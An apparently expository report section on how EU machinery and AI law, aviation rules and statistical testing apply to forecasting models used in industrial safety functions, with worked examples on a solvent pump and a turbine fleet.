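### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to anyone who sells a machine in the EU or builds one for their own use. It does not cover pumps on seagoing ships, or specially designed nuclear equipment where compliance could undermine nuclear safety.

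Under the regulation, software by itself counts as a safety component if a supplier sells it separately to fulfil a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and the machine could run without it. Software that only predicts when a bearing will need replacing would normally not qualify, because it has no safety function.

The strictest procedure applies to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and to similar systems built into machines. These are two of the six categories that require third-party assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary. A notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products, must examine them. For built-in systems, the examination covers only the learned system.

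The regulation does not define "self-evolving". If a plant fine-tunes its shutdown model every month, the system clearly changes. But most time-series foundation models have weights that stay fixed after release.

The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that frozen models are probably covered too, because they evolved during training and behave unpredictably in the way that concerns regulators, whether or not they keep learning. The risk argument is reasonable, since a frozen model can also miss a failing bearing. But Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading.

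The wording fits a narrower reading better. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning". The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour after sale, and a frozen model does not evolve.

However, a system's behaviour can change even if its weights are frozen. Some of the detectors described earlier update their alarm threshold or their store of normal data as they run, which could make a system "partially" self-evolving. Such designs also conflict with another rule in the regulation, which forbids a machine from changing its own settings if the changes could create a hazard. This rule should prevent cases like the adaptive interval described earlier, which widened until an alarm on an overheating bearing stopped within 23 minutes.

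There is no official interpretation yet. The Commission is writing a non-binding guide, and national experts endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not fully agreed on the AI chapter, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), four European machinery associations, which IBF Solutions identifies as CECE, CECIMO, EGMF and FEM, asked for the assessment rules for self-evolving systems to start at least 24 months after the guide settles their meaning. The July 2026 amendment to the regulation did not include such a delay.

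A frozen shutdown model would probably need an outside assessment however that debate is resolved. A separate list in the regulation includes "logic units to ensure safety functions", which could describe the computer that runs the model. For products on that list, manufacturers can declare conformity themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they have to involve a notified body, as the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm. Harmonised standards on AI don't yet exist under the regulation, according to EUROGIP, a French body for occupational safety.

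Whatever the procedure, a control system must withstand foreseeable attacks, and its faults or logic errors must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must keep a log of safety software versions for five years. A self-evolving system must also store data on its safety decisions for a year. A year of readings at one per minute is only about 526,000 per channel. Together with the exact model version, these readings would let an inspector reproduce every forecast.

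### When the AI Act treats a model as high-risk

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that requires third-party assessment, or if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's dates and its definition of a safety component.

A component now counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

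Whether a model that gives maintenance advice is exempt therefore depends partly on the plant's other safeguards. If the plant has abolished its inspections and nothing else would detect a failing bearing, a missed warning could injure someone, and the supplier's description of the model as an optimisation tool would not be enough to exempt it. The exemption is much easier to defend if inspections continue and an independent shutdown protects the pump.

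The amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These will cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | the amendment enters into force |
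| 20 January 2027 | the Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the listed high-risk areas, which include critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in other regulated products, and the matching requirements for machinery |

For about a year and a half, a machine builder has to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements without the detailed requirements on AI.

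The listed areas include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and the AI Act's recitals give water-pressure monitoring as an example. The same alarm software could therefore be high-risk from December 2027 on a waterworks pump, while its status on the solvent pump would depend on the rules for machinery.

Most of these duties fall on the company that turns the model into a safety product, and it may get little help from the model's developer. Under the AI Act, suppliers to a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the necessary information, but those who publish components under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt. The Commission does not have to carry over this supplier duty for machinery. A pump manufacturer that downloads open weights may have to document the quality of training data it has never seen.

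### Aviation's rules and the advice from CISA

Aviation has stricter and more concrete requirements. For large aeroplanes, a failure that could destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. That rate matches the most demanding end of SIL 4. As in IEC 61508, certifiers require a strict development process for software instead of accepting a failure rate. The usual software standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

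Such rules don't transfer easily to neural networks. For the most critical software, one of those objectives requires tests to show that each condition in the code can change the outcome of its decision. This is a demanding check for a program full of if-then rules, but a neural network consists mainly of multiplications and additions, with very few decisions. A handful of inputs could therefore satisfy the objective and reveal almost nothing about what the weights do.

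The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed additional steps for machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. Developers would define the conditions in which the model may operate, show that the training data cover them, verify the trained model, and monitor whether it stays within those conditions in service. The paper covers only models that stop learning before approval. It is guidance, but binding rules may follow, because the European Union's July amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

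A pump supplier could adopt the first of these steps before any law requires it. The permitted conditions might be loads from 40 to 100%, one reading a minute and at least six days of history from working sensors. The software would withdraw its forecast and alert the operator whenever these conditions were not met.

The broadest official advice for industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is not legally binding. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote it with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice has four principles: understand AI, consider whether a plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe practices.

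CISA and its partners list several risks that match failures in the tests described earlier. A model can lose accuracy when the production process changes. Alarm errors can cause unnecessary shutdowns or distract operators into making mistakes. Operators who rely on AI may miss a danger that the AI missed, and may forget how to run the equipment without it. These warnings also apply to maintenance advice, for which the product laws require very little.

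### One pump model in three roles

Suppose a plant has a model that forecasts the solvent pump's bearing temperature and wants to use it in one of three ways.

| | Maintenance advice | Alarm credited with reducing risk | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | a planner schedules a repair | an operator must stop the pump in time | the model's output cuts the power |
| Functional safety | no SIL for the model, but engineers check its effect on inspections | at most a tenfold risk reduction in an ordinary control system | SIL 2 for the whole chain, if nothing else protects the pump |
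| Machinery Regulation | normally no safety component | a safety component if a supplier sells it separately for this purpose | the same, with a notified body probably involved |
| AI Act | exempt unless a failure would endanger people | a safety component, and high-risk if the product needs third-party assessment | the same as for the alarm |

When the model is used for maintenance advice, it can be wrong without making the plant less safe than before, as long as the inspections and the conventional shutdown stay in place. The operator should document this condition, because a later manager may want to cut the inspections to save money. If the forecasts lead the crew to inspect less often or run bearings longer, the hazard analysis needs an update.

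The duties increase once the plant counts on the alarm to reduce risk. IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protection layer in its ordinary control system. With that credit, the automatic shutdown has to make fires only 50 times rarer instead of 500, so it can drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The lower rating is justified only if the model and the operator together prevent at least nine out of ten seizures.

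If the pump alarm caught only 8% of developing failures, as MOMENT did with high-risk windows in Wen and Chen's turbofan test, and the operator always responded, a fire would occur about once in 1,100 years. With the 82% that the small fitted network achieved, it would occur about once in 5,600 years. In both cases, the calculations on paper would still show once in 10,000 years. These figures only illustrate the effect of a missed target, because the percentages are for windows rather than failures, and a detector gets many chances to catch each failure.

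The plant can multiply the risk reductions from the alarm and the shutdown only if the two fail independently, so they can't share a thermometer. The operator also needs enough time to act, and false alarms need to be rare enough that the operator takes every alarm seriously.

In the third role, the model, thermometer, computer and motor switch must together meet the target of one failure in 500 demands. The model also needs the development evidence for a systematic capability of 2, which is harder for a pretrained network than meeting the failure target. Both requirements must be checked again after each new model version or fine-tuning, such as after a bearing replacement. A change that makes the pump more dangerous and forces a redesign of its protection may count as a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation, in which case whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's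 duties.

### Should these models stay out of safety functions?

For a hazard with a simple measurable limit, there is a strong case for keeping foundation models out of the safety function. A thermometer wired to a switch costs little, needs no forecast, and fails in ways that engineers understand. Pretrained detectors often did no better than simple formulas in tests, and they can fail when readings drift slowly or are falsified. The plant would also spend a lot on safety evidence to replace a device that already works.

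The case against a complete ban is that fixed limits also miss some dangers. A bearing's vibration may show damage long before the bearing gets hot, and some dangers, such as a drill pipe about to get stuck, have no single reading with a clear limit. In the drilling tests, Chronos-2 detected warning signs better than the small networks did. A ban could also encourage plants to call a model "advice", which would remove the duty to test it even as operators came to depend on it.

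A compromise is to let the model stop the pump but never keep it running. The wired thermometer still cuts the power at 90 °C, as the fallback does in runtime assurance, and the plant claims no risk reduction for the model. If the model misses a fault, the pump is as well protected as it would be without the model. However, the model will sometimes stop the pump unnecessarily, so the threshold would have to be far stricter than for an alarm. This arrangement is unsuitable where stopping is dangerous, as it can be for a pump that cools a reactor.

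EU law gives suppliers little incentive to add an extra stop. The AI Act defines a safety component by its purpose and the consequences of its failure, whether or not the plant's risk calculation relies on it. A model that triggers an extra stop to prevent fires is therefore likely to be a safety component, which may bring documentation requirements, but the same model sold as a maintenance adviser is probably exempt. A supplier can avoid much of the compliance work by removing the stop and leaving the operator to react to the forecast.

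## How much evidence would show that such a model is safe enough?

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent, realistic tests with no failures. Engineers at British nuclear plants run tests on this scale for simple alarm devices. There are too few recorded machine failures to test a time-series foundation model this way, although computing time would not be an obstacle. Each new version of the model may also need fresh tests. Today's evidence can support using such a model alongside an independent protection system, but not replacing that system with the model.

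### How many tests without a failure?

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act, such as an overheating bearing. Suppose a model fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure probability of p or more with 95% confidence, engineers choose n so that this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

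The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A model that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass 3,000 tests in a row about one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same factors and applies them to functions that run continuously.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence, 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence, 99% confidence |
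|---|---|---|
| fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| fails on fewer than 1 in 500 demands | 1,500 demands | 2,300 demands |
| fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| fewer than 1 dangerous failure per million hours | 3 million hours | 4.6 million hours |

One machine would take about 340 years to run for three million hours. If the model fails once during the test, showing with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands takes about 4,700 demands instead of 3,000.

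The solvent pump's shutdown is allowed to fail at most once in 500 demands. A real demand comes only once every 20 years, so waiting for 1,500 of them would take 30,000 years. Engineers have to simulate the demands instead. If each simulated overheating takes a minute, 1,500 take 25 hours.

This shortcut works only for functions that act rarely. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the rule of thumb that a program known only to have run for a certain time without failing has an even chance of failing within the same length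 of time again.

### Tests that engineers have run

*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes such tests at EDF Energy's nuclear plants in Britain. One device has to raise an alarm when a strain reading changes by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. The engineers fed it more than 3,000 random signals of about a minute each and inserted errors such as a broken wire or a power cut into roughly a tenth of them. The device missed some changes just beyond the limit because an undocumented feature rounded its time setting down to the nearest 5 seconds. The engineers changed the configuration, and a new set of tests produced no failures.

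Testing a set of motor protection relays cost £50,000 to £70,000, even though it supported only a modest claim, that the probability of failure was below one in 100. A reactor's protection system needs far more testing. In ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, the British nuclear regulator expected 50,000 tests where EDF and Areva had proposed 5,000 on the real equipment. It takes about 50,000 tests to show, with 99% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) treats that failure rate as the lowest anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system.

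These tests need a model of the inputs the device will receive in use, called an operational profile, and a way to check whether each response was correct. Both are manageable for the strain alarm, since a simple calculation shows whether the strain changed by 60 units in 7 seconds. Engineers have no such formula for deciding when a forecasting model should have warned about a worn bearing. The forecasting model's profile would also have to describe how often every realistic history of thousands of readings occurs, including histories of failing machines.

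The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) are pessimistic about AI for similar reasons. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that for most AI systems testing alone can't give significant assurance. For a model with fixed weights, this is stricter than the mathematics requires, because the formula holds whatever is inside the device. But without a credible profile, the regulators are right in practice.

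### Why 3,000 windows are not 3,000 tests

At one reading a minute, a monitoring model processes 3,000 windows in about two days. With Chronos-2's longest window, consecutive inputs share all but one of their 8,192 readings, so a model that handles one correctly will almost certainly handle the next correctly too. Windows that don't overlap start 5.7 days apart, and collecting 3,000 of them from one machine would take 47 years. Even these would not be fully independent, because they would share the same sensor, foundations and slowly wearing bearing.

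When testing fault detection, the natural unit to count is the failure. If a model raises an alarm in all 3,000 windows before one bearing seizes, it has passed one test. With n = 1, the formula gives p = 0.95, so at 95% confidence the result can't rule out that the model misses 94% of bearing failures.

More testing doesn't always increase confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) calculates the lowest confidence that the evidence justifies when an assessor is not certain that the tests are independent. In one example, the assessor starts 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, the lowest justified confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long run of successes may also mean that the tests are too easy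 or that the checker misses failures. The fall does not occur if the system might contain no faults, but that is hard to argue for a large network with known errors.

A fleet provides evidence faster, since 342 gas turbines together run for 3 million hours in a year. But Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in the new use must have the same distribution as those in the record. Suppose the fleet's turbines run steadily and each start only twice a year. The record then contains 684 starts, and if none caused a failure, it shows only that the model fails on fewer than one start in 228. At a site that starts its turbine 300 times a year, the model could fail more than once a year and still be consistent with the fleet's record.

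Some relevant conditions may be missing from the record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

Changing the model can also invalidate the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence. If the fleet's operator fine-tunes the model every month, each version runs for only 250,000 hours. That is enough to show fewer than one failure per 83,000 hours, but far too little to show fewer than one per million. Earlier results still help, since engineers can rerun the same tests on the new version, but its count of failure-free hours restarts at zero.

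### What each kind of evidence can support

Benchmark scores can justify trying a model, but not a claim about how often it will fail dangerously at a particular plant.

Engineers can run thousands of tests by injecting faults, but the results apply only to the mix of faults they chose. Suppose a model passes 3,000 of these tests. If 1% of the plant's real faults are of a kind the engineers didn't think of, and the model misses all of those, it fails on about one fault in 100 instead of the one in 1,000 the tests seemed to show.

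Replaying recorded incidents tests a model on real faults, but the test is valid only if nobody used those incidents to train the model or set its threshold. Enough incidents can be hard to find. To show with 95% confidence that a model detects at least 90% of failures, it must detect 29 out of 29, and to show at least 99%, it must detect 299 out of 299. If each turbine has a bearing failure once in ten years, a fleet of 100 would have 29 failures in about three years.

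In shadow mode, the model receives live data and records what it would have done, while the existing system stays in charge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after offline tests and replay, and before limited use with guardrails. In an experiment with upgrades to robot software, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that shadow mode exposed an average of 25 problems per run that isolated tests missed, such as unstable retries that appeared only under live timing. Isolated tests were better at finding stalled operations, so shadow mode did not replace them.

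A short shadow trial can't establish a low failure rate. *BALLAST* (2026), a proposed defence for industrial control systems, would spend 14 days in shadow mode and move on only after its tracking error had stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. Running for those 336 hours without a failure would show a rate below one failure per 112 hours. Such a trial is useful for finding a wrongly connected sensor, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to the controller's actions, since the controller never takes them. No results from a shadow trial of a time-series foundation model on industrial equipment seem to have been published.

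A plant can also limit a system's authority permanently. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that helps engineers investigate alarms at two gas power plants. Its connection to the control system is read-only, so nothing it outputs can change a setting. A forecasting model could be connected the same way.

Formal guarantees, such as conformal coverage or certified robustness bounds, hold only under their assumptions. A cautious engineer would count every violation of an assumption as a failure. If a guarantee limits failures to one in 10,000 demands when its assumptions hold, but they fail on one demand in 100, the plant can claim only a limit of about one failure in 99 demands. Proofs are more useful for a small monitor that cuts the power at 90 °C, because they need few assumptions and engineers can check them.

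Combining these kinds of evidence helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a good development record plus a long failure-free test supports only a somewhat stronger claim than the test alone. The gain is smaller still if the different kinds of evidence share a weakness, for example if the injected faults and the shadow trial both come from periods of steady load.

### An assurance case for a turbine model

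An assurance case explains why a system is acceptable for a particular use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy in which evidence, such as test results, supports detailed claims, which support the top claim. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the top claim should name the model version, the operating conditions, the system's authority and the acceptable risk. Engineers also record known doubts, called defeaters, which are the subject of *Defeater Cards* (2026).

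Suppose an operator has 40 gas turbines and a model that warns of bearing failures. The operator wants to inspect the bearings every three months instead of every month. The model only advises, and an independent vibration switch can still stop each turbine. The three regulators warn that a similar cut in a nuclear plant's turbine maintenance could put extra demands on the reactor's protection.

The top claim might be: "At loads from 40 to 100%, version 3 gives at least a week's warning of at least 90% of bearing failures, so quarterly inspections will not increase emergency stops." The table outlines the argument, using invented evidence.

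| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| The switch works without the model | wiring review and regular trip tests | more bearing failures would mean more demands on it |
| **The model detects at least 90% of failures a week ahead (weakest link)** | replay of 12 recorded failures, all detected | 12 are too few |
| False alarms are rare enough for crews to respond | six months in shadow mode on all 40 turbines | no summer heat in the trial |
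| The software rejects faulty readings | injected stuck, drifting and missing signals | engineers chose the faults |
| The installed model is the one they tested | file checks and identical test outputs | a later software update could change the outputs |

Detecting 12 failures out of 12 shows, at 95% confidence, only that the model detects at least 78% of failures. If it had missed one of the 12, the figure would be 66%. The evidence therefore doesn't yet support quarterly inspections. At four failures a year across the fleet, the 17 additional detections would take more than four years to collect. The operator could collect them sooner by using records from other companies, provided that their turbines, sensors and loads match its own.

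A pretrained model also weakens the part of the safety case that covers development. ONR asks for both a high-quality development process and an independent examination of the finished system, but a plant that downloads a model can arrange only the examination. ONR allows other measures to compensate for such gaps if the operator can justify them.

### What has to continue after approval

The operator first has to keep the approved version fixed, including the weights, scaling code, alarm threshold and software libraries, because a change to any of these can change an alarm. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) describes a registry that records a model with its data-preparation, delivery and monitoring scripts and their software environments. *Smart Manufacturing* (2025), on a steel plant, requires the exported model to return the same output as the original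 for every input. Engineers cannot test every input, but they can run a stored set of windows after each installation and compare the results.

Conventional software should check that the inputs stay within the approved conditions and withhold the forecast when they don't. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also recommend monitoring for two kinds of drift. In data drift, the readings no longer resemble the original data, and software can detect this straight away. In model drift, the relation the model learned has changed, for example because a new lubricant makes worn bearings run cooler. Detecting this change may require knowing which bearings were damaged.

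Such labels arrive late or not at all. If a plant has four bearing failures a year, a model that stopped detecting them would go unnoticed for three months on average. If a crew replaces a bearing after an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have failed unless someone examines the old part. The operator should therefore examine every bearing it replaces, along with a random sample of those the model rates as healthy. If 60 bearings chosen at random from those rated healthy show no damage, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of that group are damaged. Because inspections supply these labels, doing fewer of them also makes it harder to notice when the model gets worse.

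The operator should write the rule for withdrawing the model before anyone has a reason to defend it. In *BALLAST*'s cautious second phase, any violation returns the system to a fixed configuration and alerts the operator. For the turbines, the triggers could be one missed bearing failure, a mismatch in the stored test outputs, or readings outside the approved conditions for more than an hour a day. After any of these, the operator would resume monthly inspections until engineers had found the cause and updated the assurance case. The operator therefore has to keep enough trained staff to restart those inspections at short notice.
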